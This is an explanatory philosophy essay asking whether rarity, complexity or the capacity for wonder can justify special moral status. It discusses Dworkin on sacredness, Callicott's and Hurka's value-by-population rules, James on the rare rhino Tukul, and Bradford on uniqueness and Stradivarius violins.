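# Can Rarity, Complexity or the Capacity for Wonder Justify Special Moral Status?

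## Moral status, value and the sacred

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can have duties to it and not only duties concerning it. Almost everyone thinks human beings have high moral status. The traditional Western explanation is that God made human beings in his own image, so each human life is sacred. Many people who no longer believe this still think that human beings, or living and thinking things generally, deserve special protection, and some look for the reason in nature. They point out that life appears to be rare in the universe, that the human brain is extremely complex, and that nothing can replace a person who has died. Human beings can also wonder why there is a world at all, which no other known animal seems to do.

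Philosophers disagree about whether natural facts such as rarity, complexity or the capacity for wonder can support the protections that people once justified by sacredness. Part of the difficulty is that people can easily slide from calling a thing valuable to calling it sacred, and then to crediting it with moral status. These are separate claims, and one can be true of a thing without the others.

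### Moral status and its ranks

In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) say that a thing has moral status if moral agents (beings who can act rightly or wrongly) have obligations about how they treat it, and have them for its sake. Breaking a stranger's arm wrongs the stranger, and so does smashing the stranger's car, because the duty not to smash it isn't for the car's sake. To show that cruelty to an animal isn't wrong only because it upsets the animal's owner, DeGrazia and Millum describe someone who beats a wild bird to death where nobody will ever find out. The act is wrong even though it damages no one's property and hurts no one's feelings. They argue that the best explanation is that the duty was owed to the bird.

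They also require that the obligations rest on the being's interests. In their view, only sentient creatures, those capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences, have interests, so a tree or a species cannot have moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses a looser definition, under which an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for the entity's own sake, so that others can wrong it. An ancient forest may be both rare and complex, but it is not sentient. Under the narrower definition, no amount of rarity or complexity could give the forest moral status, while the looser one leaves the question open.

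Full moral status is the highest rank of moral status, and people usually think all ordinary adult humans hold it equally. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) compares such rankings with the British peerage, in which an earl ranks above a viscount and a viscount above a baron. Philosophers have hardly worked out what the lower ranks of moral status involve, but the top rank is much clearer. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the benefit of others. A hospital may not kill one healthy visitor to obtain organs for five patients. Researchers who would kill a rabbit in an experiment may not kill a person in the same experiment. The presumption can be overridden, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is reason to regret the act deeply. Some considerations carry no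 weight at all against the presumption, such as the pleasure a killer would take in the killing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, some philosophers think full moral status also includes other claims, such as a stronger claim to help or a claim to fair treatment. For example, a teacher should divide lunches fairly among children, but a farmer need not divide feed fairly between cows and chickens. Full moral status does not bring full freedom, since a seven-year-old has it and adults may still overrule her for her own good. Many also hold that, other things being equal, it is equally wrong to kill anyone with full moral status, so killing an old man is as bad as killing a young one, even though the young man loses more years.

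Most accounts of what earns a being this rank name a mental capacity. Different philosophers have proposed the ability to will, the ability to plan for the future, self-awareness and the capacity to care. The capacity for wonder would be another such candidate. Rarity and complexity are more unusual proposals because neither is an ability; a snowflake, for example, can have an intricate structure without being able to do anything.

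A special privilege is any treatment that some beings receive, and others do not, because of their status, such as priority in a rescue, protection against being traded off for a greater total benefit, or deference to their wishes. For example, if firefighters rescue a tenant from a burning house before the cat because the tenant has higher status, the tenant receives a special privilege.

Not every priority reflects a difference in moral status. A father who saves his own daughter before a neighbour's child need not think that the neighbour's child ranks lower, because he has an extra duty as her father. The tenant's priority over the cat may not depend on status either. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. If they are right, the tenant should go first because the tenant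 has more to lose, even if tenant and cat have the same status. (McMahan thinks, for other reasons, that their status does differ.) Evidence for a special privilege therefore has to come from cases in which one being has the stronger claim even though need, loss and personal ties are equal.

### Value and Napoleon's hat

A thing can be extremely valuable and have no moral status. *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life* (2021) gives the example of an antique vase, which may be worth a great deal although nothing that happens is good or bad for it. The paper claims that a being's moral status is completely independent of its value. Assessing such a strong claim requires knowing which kind of value is meant, and a single object is enough to distinguish the main kinds.

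Napoleon wore black felt hats on campaign. The intrinsic value of one of these hats is whatever value it has because of its own internal properties, such as the quality of the felt and the elegance of the shape. A modern copy that matched it fibre for fibre would have the same intrinsic value. The hat's extrinsic value is the value it has because of its relations to other things. It would keep the rain off someone's head, a collector would pay a large sum for it, and Napoleon wore it. The copy would keep the rain off equally well, but it would lack any value that comes from Napoleon having worn the original.

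A second question is whether people value the hat as a means or for its own sake. A dealer who buys it to resell values it as a means. A museum curator may want it to survive simply because it is Napoleon's hat, even if it earns nothing and teaches historians nothing new. The curator credits the hat with final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, but does so because of the hat's relation to Napoleon, so final value can be extrinsic.

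For a long time philosophers did not draw this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, they customarily used "in itself" and "for its own sake" as if the phrases meant the same. They reached intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need, for example, is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the questions must lead to something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else. The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for such things by imagining each one existing in absolute isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. Some people think that pleasure would pass. Napoleon's hat would lose most of what makes it special, because in isolation it would have no connection to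 Napoleon.

Rarity is like the hat's history in this respect. How rare a thing is depends on what else exists, so any value it owes to its rarity is extrinsic, though that value may still be final. Complexity, by most measures, depends on internal structure, so it could in principle confer intrinsic value. So could a capacity for wonder, if it consists in how a mind works.

### What sacredness adds

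To call a thing sacred is to hold that its value makes it inviolable once it exists, no matter how many others of its kind there are. The most influential secular account of this idea comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who developed it to explain what divides people over abortion and euthanasia.

Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, distinguishes things that people want more of, such as knowledge, from things that they must not destroy once they exist, such as great paintings. He did not wish that the Venetian painter Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but would have been appalled if someone deliberately destroyed one of those that exist. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, writes that people cherish each such painting for what it is and are not trying to accumulate a stock. Dworkin thinks that human life is sacred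 in the same way. Few people believe that every additional human being improves the world, yet most believe that once a life has begun, it is important that it not go to waste.

Dworkin thinks it matters so much that a sacred thing already exists because it embodies a creative investment, which destroying it would waste. In a human life, part of this investment is natural. Believers say that God made each human being, but someone without religion can say that evolution did and feel the same awe at the result. Dworkin cites Hamlet's "What a piece of work is a man!" as a sign of how familiar the secular form is. The rest of the investment is human. Parents and a culture shape a child, and as she grows up her own choices increasingly shape her, until her personality and ambitions are something like a work of art. Dworkin warns against taking this comparison literally, since it would be dangerous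 to value people for their beauty or style, as we value paintings. Neither source of investment requires a god, so on this account a thoroughly secular person can hold human life sacred.

The appeal to investment explains why contraception and killing are so different. Both result in less human life than there might have been, but nobody has invested anything in a life that never begins. It also explains why most people think the death of a fifteen-year-old is worse than that of a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. Dworkin describes the badness of a death as rising from birth until late childhood or early adolescence, staying level until at least very early middle age, and then falling toward extreme old age. An adolescent has made plans and formed attachments that her death frustrates, while a very old person has usually seen most such investments fulfilled.

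Dworkin does not let this curve determine anyone's rights. He holds that murdering a depressed and disabled eighty-year-old whom nobody likes is as heinous as murdering anyone else, even if the waste of life is smaller. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1993, explains that rights belong to the part of morality that concerns what we owe to other individuals, while sacredness is an impersonal value. A visitor who carves his initials into Michelangelo's *Pietà* may wrong the people who would have enjoyed it, but he also fails to respect the statue, which is a fault regardless of anyone's claims. Sacredness by itself therefore does not amount to moral status, and a person can think abortion gravely wrong without supposing that a newly implanted embryo has interests or rights. *Dignity and Abortion in Law, Philosophy, and Bioethics* (2026) still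 draws on Dworkin for this point.

Dworkin calls the value of sacred things "intrinsic", meaning that it doesn't depend on what people happen to want or need or on what is good for them. "Final value" is a more accurate name, because the investment in a thing is a fact about its history, just as Napoleon's ownership is a fact about his hat's history.

Dworkin offers his account as a description of what people believe. He declines to defend the beliefs and allows that they may all be "inconsistent superstitions", so the account does not establish that they are true. Critics have attacked it both as a description and as a possible justification. Rakowski, in *The Sanctity of Human Life* (1994), doubts the description. He thinks most people troubled by abortion, apart from those who think God forbids it, believe that the fetus already has some of the moral claim of the reasoning being it could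 become. If he is right, their conviction is about something close to moral status, and the comparison with art misrepresents it.

The legal scholar Michael Perry (1994), in *The Gospel According to Dworkin*, goes further and asks whether the secular version is coherent. Perry argues that every value is a value for someone, whether a human being, another living thing or God, so a value independent of any benefit to anyone is unintelligible. A believer can at least say that a stranger's life is sacred because the stranger is a child of God and so a brother or sister. An unbeliever who asserts that all human life is sacred, without a picture of the world to support the claim, has in Perry's judgment expressed something like an aesthetic preference. Dworkin's unbeliever does have such a picture, which includes evolution and human culture, but it explains how people came to exist, and a further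 argument is needed to show why killing them is prohibited. DeGrazia and Millum are sceptical for a more practical reason. They suspect that many common attitudes to human life are prejudices or overgeneralizations that would not survive careful criticism.

### How an appeal to natural facts differs

Someone who appeals to rarity, complexity or wonder is trying to supply the argument that Dworkin left out, and the result differs from his view. If five hundred unknown Tintorettos turned up in a Venetian attic, burning a Tintoretto would be as wrong as before on Dworkin's account, because each embodies the painter's work. But if Tintorettos owed part of their value to rarity, the discovery would make each one less valuable.

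Complexity does not depend on numbers in this way, and it does not depend on the past either. If a freak accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living woman, the duplicate would be exactly as complex as the original, although evolution, parents and her own choices had played no part in making her. Complexity might also be like knowledge, in that more is always better. People would then have a reason to create complex beings, and a defender of the complexity account would need a further principle to explain why they may not destroy one such being to make two. The two approaches sometimes merge. *At the Edge of Viability* (2011), which discusses the care of extremely premature infants, describes one conception of the sanctity of life as resting on "high intricacy of structure and functioning", which is a form of complexity.

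Wonder also figures in Dworkin's account, but as something people feel when they observe a life. He quotes the scene in *Anna Karenina* in which Levin watches the birth of his son and cannot get used to the idea that a new human being exists. Someone who bases special value on the capacity for wonder would look to the son's own mind, and a newborn cannot yet ask questions about the universe. On Dworkin's account, the baby's life was sacred even before birth.

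Each of these appeals to nature can follow the same pattern of argument:

1. These beings are rare, highly complex or capable of wonder.
2. That fact makes them especially valuable.
3. Moral agents owe special privileges to especially valuable beings.

It follows that moral agents owe these beings special privileges. The reasoning is valid if "especially valuable" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, a condition that is easy to overlook. A person might accept step 2 because human beings seem precious in the way a masterpiece is, and then accept step 3 because we obviously owe something to beings who have claims of their own.

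The steps face different objections. The truth of step 1, which looks like a plain statement of fact, depends on how one sorts and measures things. Human beings are the only species known to do astronomy, but there are more than eight billion of them, so whether they are rare depends on whether one counts species or individuals. Finding life on many other planets would undermine the claim that life is rare but not the claim that it is complex. One objection to step 2 is that some things have the favoured property but no special value. The pattern of cracks in a particular paving stone, for example, is unique and may be very intricate. Perry's doubt about values that benefit no one also applies to step 2.

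Step 3 has to get from value to moral status. A person could accept the first two steps and agree that humanity is precious, but deny that being precious gives it moral claims. Immanuel Kant's contrast between things that have a price and persons who have dignity is one famous attempt to explain what more a claim requires. Waldron finds the same gap in Dworkin. He observes that the value of a small child's life gives rise to rights while the value of a statue or a species does not, and he thinks *Life's Dominion* does too little to explain the difference.

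## Rarity

The simplest appeal to nature holds that an individual matters more when there are few others like it. Many people already think this way about animals. In *Rarity and Endangerment*, James (2024) imagines a zoo visitor, Maria, who sees a young rhino named Tukul and finds him wonderful. When the zookeeper tells her that Tukul is one of the last Javan rhinos, she comes to think of him as precious too. James supposes that Maria is right and that Tukul has some extra value because there are so few Javan rhinos, then asks where that value comes from.

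Any extra value Tukul has because Javan rhinos are rare cannot come from his body or mind, which would be the same if Javan rhinos were as common as cattle. The best-known arguments about the value of animals are therefore of little help. The American philosopher Tom Regan, for example, held that an animal like Tukul has inherent value because he is the "subject-of-a-life", and that is true of him however many other rhinos exist. Conservation biologists care about numbers, but they mostly want the species to survive, and few ask whether each remaining rhino has become more valuable.

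### Rare as what?

James points out that, strictly speaking, no species can be rarer than another, because there is exactly one of each. When people call the Javan rhino rare, the rarity belongs to the individual rhinos, and it means that there are few of them. Schurink (2024) likewise argues in *How the rarity of species influences our duties* that a species either exists or does not, and that only its members can be few. Biologists sometimes also call an organism rare because it lives in one small area. James sets that use aside because a beetle that lives in its millions on a single island is rare everywhere else but not rare without qualification.

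Even an individual is rare only as a member of some kind, and every individual belongs to many kinds. Tukul is one of a handful of Javan rhinos, but he is also one of a vast number of mammals. Anyone can make a thing rare by describing it in more detail. An office worker who is one of eight billion human beings may also be the only left-handed cellist on her street. Until someone names the kind, the claim that a thing matters more because it is rare has no definite meaning. If any kind will do, everything is the only member of some kind, so rarity gives no reason to prefer one thing to another.

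James uses species as the relevant kind, which is the natural choice for animals, but biologists revise their classifications. Suppose they reclassify a single species of 40,000 antelope as four species of 10,000. Each antelope then belongs to a kind a quarter of the size, but it would be strange if the reclassification had made it more valuable. A defender of rarity could reply that the change only revealed how rare the animals already were. That is a fair reply if the lines between species mark real divisions in nature, but it doesn't explain why a division by ancestry should affect an animal's value when a division by coat colour does not.

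A more principled way to choose the kind is to consider why the thing is valuable. If people prize an antelope for a horn shape found in only one of the four populations, the kind that matters is antelope with that horn shape, however zoologists classify them. If Tukul matters because he can suffer and enjoy himself, the kind that matters is sentient animals, and he is one of billions. The same test poses a problem for anyone who bases the value of each human being on rarity. Whatever makes people valuable, whether reason, self-awareness or love, more than eight billion living people have it or something close to it. Counting species instead of individuals would not help, because it would make humanity as a whole rare without making any individual human being rare.

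In the online essay *What is the value of a species?*, a former conservation researcher goes further, arguing that an animal's rarity is a fact about the world around it, unlike its diet or number of legs. An oryx is the same animal whatever happens to other oryxes. This does not prove that rarity is irrelevant to value, since a hat can be valuable because Napoleon owned it, which is also partly a fact about something else. But anyone who thinks rarity matters has to explain how distant events that never affect an animal can change its worth.

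### Value that falls as numbers rise

The American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott made the boldest claim about numbers. In a 1980 passage that James quotes, he wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer, or any other specimen, is "inversely proportional to the population of the species". He was defending the land ethic of the ecologist Aldo Leopold, which judges plants and animals by what they contribute to the ecological community. Callicott did not exempt human beings, and suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many of them as bears.

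Inverse proportion means that when the population doubles, the worth of each deer halves. If there are N deer, each is worth k/N, where k is a fixed amount. Assuming that a herd is worth the sum of what its members are worth, the herd comes to

N × (k/N) = k

whatever its size. Let k be 10,000. Ten thousand deer are then worth 1 each. If hunters shoot all but ten, the survivors are worth 1,000 each, and the herd is still worth 10,000. The total changes only when the last deer dies, and then it falls from 10,000 to nothing.

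On this reading, the first 9,999 deaths cause no loss of value, and each makes the remaining deer more precious. Likewise, a plague that killed half of humanity would leave the human race as valuable as before. Callicott might accept this result for deer, since he derives the value of the parts from the value of the whole. He could add that wolves and forests need a large herd, so most of the killings would do harm. But that harm would be to the wolves and forests, and the preciousness of the deer would not explain it.

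A gentler reading takes k/N to be the amount that the world loses when one of N deer dies. The first of ten deaths costs k/10, the next k/9, and so on up to k for the last. A herd of N deer is then worth

k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which is about 2.9k for ten deer and 9.8k for ten thousand. Every death now costs something, and the last deaths cost the most, which is closer to what people believe about endangered animals. But the sum grows so slowly that losing half of any large population costs only about 0.7k, while losing its last member costs k. Applied to people, the rule makes the deaths of four billion out of eight billion a smaller loss than the death of the last human being on Earth. Few people would accept that.

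Thomas Hurka proposed a more careful rule three years after Callicott. His *Value and population size* (1983) starts from the thought that an increase in population has more value when the population is small. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka supported this with the example of endangered animals. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because there are few of them, and perhaps something similar holds for human beings.

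Hurka was trying to solve a puzzle about population. If the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, then for any population of very happy people there is a better one, perhaps unimaginably large, in which every life is barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging outcomes by average well-being avoids it, but then a couple living alone in paradise would make the world worse by having children who were very slightly less happy than themselves. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives the general form of a compromise like Hurka's:

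value of a population = average well-being × g(n)

Here n is the number of people, and g(n) rises with n but levels off toward a ceiling, as in g(n) = 1,000n/(n + 1,000). With this formula, an eleventh person raises g by about 0.98. After a thousand people, one more raises it by about 0.25, and after a million, by about a millionth. Because g never passes its ceiling, the total value of lives barely worth living can't exceed a fixed amount, however many there are, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

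Hurka's rule differs from Callicott's in two ways. Under Hurka's rule, the total keeps rising as members are added, whereas Callicott's stays flat, so a larger population at the same level of well-being is always better. And in Greaves's statement of the rule, the population includes everybody who ever lives. A death may lower someone's well-being by shortening her life, but it does not reduce the size of the population. The rule therefore bears much more on creating people than on killing them. It also gives each person's well-being equal weight in the average, so the arrival of the eight-billionth person may add little to the world without her being worth any less than the others.

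The rule has serious problems even as a view about creating people. Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, argues that it inherits nearly all the faults of judging by the average. In Sider's version of one of Hudson's examples, someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone. Whether this makes the world better or worse can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The hermit lowers the average if there were very many Egyptians with splendid lives, but raises it if they were miserable. Sider and Hudson both find it absurd that the Egyptians should make a difference. A similar doubt applies to Tukul, whose worth would depend on rhinos he will never meet.

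Sider showed that a theory of declining value can avoid the hermit objection. His formula ranks happy people from the best off to the worst off and gives each one slightly less weight than the person before, so that adding a happy life always improves the world. Greaves points out that the formula favors inequality. If Jim has a well-being of 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 units from Jim to Bob would leave them equal at 60, but under the formula this makes the world worse, because Jim's well-being had the greater weight. Sider offered the formula only to show that it was possible and did not recommend it.

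In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, the economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Orri Stefánsson (2021) ask how quickly value could decline in practice. They assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and that adding one person with an excellent life by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, does not make the world worse. They show that, under these assumptions, views like Hurka's imply that some huge populations of people with lives barely worth living are better than smaller populations of people who are all very well off. g must still be climbing steadily at the actual size of the human population, or adding the professor would make the world worse. Rarity could then make little difference to the value of an additional person unless humanity were far smaller than it is.

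### Rarity as an amplifier

James has a simpler objection: Callicott's rule applies to everything, so even a very harmful organism would become precious as it died out. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century and now survives only in laboratory stocks, but hardly anyone thinks each remaining virus has become precious.

The philosopher Levi Tenen therefore suggested, in a 2020 article that James discusses, that rarity may only amplify value a thing already has. One can picture this amplifier thesis as multiplication. Suppose a thing has a value v apart from its rarity, and multiply v by a factor that is 1 for very common things and higher for rarer ones. If v is zero, the result is zero however rare the thing is, which is why the cow with the patch shaped like Portugal need not be worth more than the rest of the herd.

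If rarity strictly multiplied value, it would also make bad things worse. *What is the value of a species?* seems to accept this, since it calls rarity an intensifier and observes that people feel lucky to see a rare bird and unlucky to catch a rare disease. But the patient is probably unlucky because the disease was unlikely to strike and doctors may know little about how to treat it. A rare disease with the same symptoms and treatment as a common one would hurt no more. Tenen's wording avoids the problem by limiting the effect to good things, although he should explain why rarity would work in only one direction.

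Tenen thinks that rarity can amplify a thing's final value, its value for its own sake. Some philosophers deny that final value can depend on what else exists. Kagan (1998), who calls final value "intrinsic value", argues in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that we should at least leave the possibility open. James also finds the idea coherent, and disagrees with Miles Tucker, who thinks it confused.

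Still, James doubts that Javan rhinos have more final value because they are rare. He suspects that their rarity draws attention to value they had all along. Maria may have walked past many animals without much thought until the zookeeper's remark made her stop and look properly at Tukul. If so, she correctly recognized Tukul's value but wrongly attributed it to rarity.

The two explanations have different implications if explorers find fifty thousand healthy Javan rhinos in a remote forest. If rarity amplifies final value, the discovery makes Tukul worth less for his own sake, whereas if rarity only focuses attention, he is worth as much as before and visitors have less to remind them of it. James's explanation seems better for Tukul himself, because his pain would be no milder after the discovery and he would lose just as much by dying. *What is the value of a species?* makes the same point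 about a crow, whose death is no less painful because it has many flockmates. Someone who values Tukul as one values a painting may judge differently, because a painting has no point of view from which things go well or badly. The amplifier thesis is therefore most plausible for objects, and much less so for beings whose lives matter to them.

Even if rarity amplifies value, it cannot explain why anything is valuable, because there must already be some value to amplify. A person who says that human beings are precious because they are rare must first say what is good about them, and that answer will provide most of the justification. The thesis also threatens equality if it applies to individual people. If peoples count as kinds whose rarity matters, a member of a tribe of two hundred would be worth more than a citizen of a country of a hundred million.

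### What else could make Tukul precious

Maria's judgment may still be correct if it is not about final value. James lists several ways in which rarity, or the danger of extinction that usually comes with it, could make Tukul valuable for the sake of something else. One is that zoo visitors get a bittersweet pleasure from seeing an animal that may soon be gone, and pleasure is good. Another is that a rare animal in the wild may play an important part in its ecosystem, and each animal contributes more when only a few remain. Of these two, only the first applies to Tukul, because he lives in a zoo.

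A less familiar possibility is constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of a valuable whole. If the Javan rhino species is valuable and Tukul is part of it, he shares in that value, and he makes up a larger part of the species when there are fewer other rhinos. Callicott's rule makes more sense as a measure of this share. If the species is worth k and has N equal members, each member's share is k/N. This doesn't imply that a rhino's share is all that is lost when it dies, just as a shareholder's stake is not all that is lost when she dies.

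The argument needs the species to be valuable in its own right, or at least for some reason other than the value of its members. Gunn (1980) concludes in *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?* that only an ethic that values every species and ecological wholes can explain why exterminating a species is wrong. The argument also needs organisms to be parts of their species in the way that cells are parts of a body, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether they are. James adds that Tukul's share of the species depends on which rhinos it includes. If it includes only the rhinos alive today, Tukul is a large part of it. But if it includes every Javan rhino since the early Pleistocene, more than a million years ago, the species has been growing all along, and Tukul is a smaller part of it than a rhino born in 1800 was at the time, even though Javan rhinos were more common then. For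 these reasons James calls the appeal to constitutive value highly contentious.

James has more confidence in what he calls progenitive value, the value an animal has because it could breed and so help to save its species. He takes saving the species to mean preventing its extinction over about the next fifty years, or three rhino generations. He says that progenitive value tends to rise exponentially as numbers fall. To see why, suppose a species will survive if at least one of its females breeds, and each female has an even chance of breeding. A lone female adds a half to the species' chance of survival. If there are two females, each adds a quarter to the chance the other already provides. With ten, each adds about a thousandth, and with twenty, about a millionth.

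Progenitive value, an organism's value as a means of saving its species, depends more on how endangered the species is than on how few members it has. Plants of a kind that has always grown in small but stable numbers are rare without being endangered. Rats would be endangered, even with billions still alive, if a scientist who hated them were about to flip a coin to decide whether to release a virus deadly to all of them. An animal's progenitive value also depends on its sex and fertility. James imagines that only three fertile Javan rhinos remain, Tukul and two females, and that both females then die without young. Tukul is now rarer, so he should be worth more than ever if rarity amplifies value, yet his progenitive value has collapsed because he has no one to breed with. Similarly, if there are ninety-nine males and one female, and the female dies, each male becomes slightly rarer but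 loses nearly all of his progenitive value.

Tukul is now what biologists call an endling, the last living member of his species. He loses his progenitive value but gains persistence value, because the species exists only as long as he does. His survival constitutes the survival of the species rather than causing it, in the way a breeding rhino would cause there to be more rhinos. If five rhinos were left, none would individually have persistence value, because any one could die and the species would go on.

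The value of delaying an extinction by the few years an old rhino has left depends on why extinction is bad. The delay is trivial compared with the millions of years over which the lineage evolved, but it may matter a good deal to people who love rhinos and will grieve when they are gone.

James's last suggestion, which he admits is speculative, concerns the loss of a way of experiencing the world. He describes a retired man named Alfred, who keeps in his bedside drawer his mother's ring and a pebble he found on a family holiday fifty years ago. When Alfred dies, the ring and pebble remain, but nobody will ever see them quite as he did. James calls the world as a person experiences it a lifeworld, and thinks the loss of one like Alfred's is bad in itself, whether or not it is bad for Alfred. If Alfred's wife Josie survives him, much of what things meant to him survives in her. If he was the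 last member of his people and the last speaker of their language, far less survives, and James concludes that his death is worse in that respect. He thinks the same may be true of the last Javan rhino, and even more so of the last rhino of any species.

This account fits the common feeling that the death of an endling is especially sad, but it depends on how similar minds are and has little to do with how many there are. A million people with very different minds could each have high lifeworld value, while two people who saw everything alike would each have less. The account also implies that the death of an eccentric recluse is, in one respect, worse than the death of someone whose outlook his whole village shares. James says this is only one respect among several, so he need not hold that the recluse should be rescued first.

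None of these values gives anyone a duty to Tukul himself. People who guard him for his genes, or to help his species or his way of seeing the world last a little longer, do so for the sake of something else. They might even have reason to treat him badly. If he would breed only in a small concrete enclosure that made him miserable, his high progenitive value would be a reason to keep him there.

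Schurink finds that neither a wild animal's own rarity nor the value of its species creates stronger duties to it. He does accept stronger duties to rare wild animals when they depend on their group to survive, the group is in danger of extinction, and unjust human treatment made it rare. A population of rhinos that hunters had reduced to fifty would qualify if its members needed one another to live, but one that had always numbered fifty would not, although its members would be just as rare. Rarity matters in his account mainly as a sign that someone has wronged the animals and owes them a remedy.

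### Do people value rare animals more?

Maria's reaction is common, and two ecologists at the Université Paris-Sud tried to measure it in *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time* (Angulo and Courchamp, 2009). In 2006 they set up a web page with buttons for two slideshows of animal photographs, one labelled "rare" and the other "common", with no further information about the animals. The buttons swapped positions at random. After a click, a progress bar moved quickly to halfway, then slowed and filled after six minutes, but the slideshow never started. The researchers recorded which button each visitor chose, how long the visitor waited before giving up, and how often the visitor tried again. They had invited university staff and students by email, along with newsgroups on nature, sport and photography, and nobody knew the page was an experiment until it was over.

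In two weeks, 2,560 people made 4,941 usable attempts to view a slideshow. Of the 1,240 who tried only once, 60.2% chose the rare animals, as did 67.4% of the 347 who tried the same slideshow several times. The remaining 973 tried both slideshows, and 50.9% of them started with the rare animals. Overall, about 58% of visitors chose the rare animals first.

The evidence on waiting is more mixed. During the six minutes in which the bar was filling, visitors waited longer for the rare slideshow. Among those who waited beyond that point, for up to four hours, the choice of slideshow made no difference to how long they waited. People who returned repeatedly to one slideshow spent longer on the rare animals, but people who made a single attempt spent longer on the common ones. Angulo and Courchamp suggest that some visitors saved the best until last and then gave up sooner on their second choice,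 although visitors who made only one attempt never reached a second choice. People also did not make significantly more attempts to see the rare animals. The experiment is evidence of a moderate preference for looking at rare animals, at least among people connected with a French university and their online contacts, but it is weaker evidence that people will put up with more trouble to see them.

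Preferring to look at something is also different from judging that it is worth more. A visitor may click on "rare" because she has already seen plenty of pigeons. *What is the value of a species?* describes a similar argument, that people value rare animals more because they encounter them less often. If that explains the preference, the rare animal need not be any more valuable than a pigeon. Even if visitors had said that rare animals matter more, they could have been wrong. James says at the start of his paper that to have value is to deserve to be valued, and that people can value a thing that doesn't deserve it.

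*Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) argues that people place an "exaggerated value on rarity" and that this can wipe out the animals they prize. Normally the last members of a species are too expensive to hunt down. But if buyers pay more as a species becomes scarcer, hunting remains profitable, which makes the species scarcer still and raises the price again. Egg collectors are one example. *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species* (Gross, 2006) reports the death of Colin Watson, widely regarded as Britain's most notorious illegal egg collector. He fell from a twelve-metre tree, allegedly while trying to reach a rare egg, though his son said he had given up collecting years before.

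Trophy hunters also pay for rarity. In *Size, Rarity and Charisma*, Johnson, Kansky and colleagues (2010) found that hunters in Africa paid more for trophies from more threatened species of antelope, buffalo and their relatives. Body size and trophy size also raised the price. Hunters pay the higher price for permission to kill the animal, so the price isn't evidence that the animal matters more for its own sake, which would be a reason not to kill it.

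A defender of rarity might answer that moral philosophy has to start somewhere, and that a widespread conviction that rare animals are precious deserves some weight. It does, but there are other possible explanations for the conviction, including curiosity, prestige and the fear of missing a last chance. These would make people want rare things even if rarity added nothing to their worth. The preference does show that rare animals give pleasure, and so have value as a source of it, but this value depends on what people believe. If the zookeeper had been lying and Javan rhinos were common, Maria would have felt the same thrill, and Tukul would have been just as valuable for giving it to her.

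## Uniqueness and irreplaceability

A thing that is the only one of its kind is as rare as possible, and many people think this makes it especially precious. In 1965 the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley gave the example of a stamp with part of its picture upside down. The stamp seems valuable for its own sake, yet it is special only because nearly all the others were printed correctly. Kagan and others later used similar cases to argue that a thing's value for its own sake (its final value) can be extrinsic, meaning that it can depend on how the thing relates to other things.

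The philosopher Gwen Bradford agrees in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, but she denies that uniqueness adds to final value, which she calls "intrinsic value". She thinks the last surviving Stradivarius violin would be precious because nobody could ever make another, not because it would be unlike other violins.

### When being different matters

Beardsley probably had in mind the Inverted Jenny, an American 24-cent stamp of 1918 with its aeroplane mistakenly printed upside down. Only one sheet of 100 stamps is known to have the error, so these stamps are very rare but not unique. The British Guiana 1¢ Magenta, by contrast, is the only stamp of its kind.

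Bradford calls a thing qualitatively unique if it differs in some respect from the other members of its kind and those others are similar to one another. The second condition excludes snowflakes. All snowflakes are supposed to be different, but hardly anyone thinks each one is valuable for its own sake. There is no standard snowflake for an unusual one to differ from, whereas an Inverted Jenny differs from a great many correctly printed stamps.

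Being qualitatively unique isn't enough to make a thing valuable either. If a factory machine jams and produces one toothbrush curled like a corkscrew, that toothbrush is unique but worthless. Beardsley and Kagan therefore claim only that uniqueness amplifies value a thing already has. Bradford argues that even an old stamp, made only to pay for postage, has final value to amplify, because it is a relic. Bradford compares it to the coins in a hoard of thousands of Roman coins, none of them unique but each valuable as a relic of a vanished civilization.

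### A reason to destroy violins?

About 650 Stradivarius violins still exist. Bradford argues that if uniqueness adds to final value, there is something to be said for destroying 649 of them. The argument has three premises:

1. A valuable thing becomes more valuable for its own sake if it becomes unique.
2. If an action would add to the final value in the world, there is some reason to do it.
3. Destroying all but one Stradivarius would make the last one unique.

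On this argument, there is some reason to destroy the other 649 violins, though their loss would count enormously against it. Bradford rejects even this weak conclusion. She thinks that making the last violin unique would be no reason at all to destroy the others. The same reasoning would imply that there is some reason to kill all but one of the giant pandas. If astronomers discovered life on a second planet, it would also imply that there is some reason to destroy that life so that Earth could again be the only living planet.

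Defenders of uniqueness might look for gentler ways to increase it. Printing more upside-down Jennies would only make them common. Painting green and white stripes on a Stradivarius would make it more distinctive, but nobody has any reason to do that. A couple who buy a house identical to all the others on the street may have good reason to repaint the front door, but that reason is to suit their own taste. They would gain nothing from a door that was unique but hideous.

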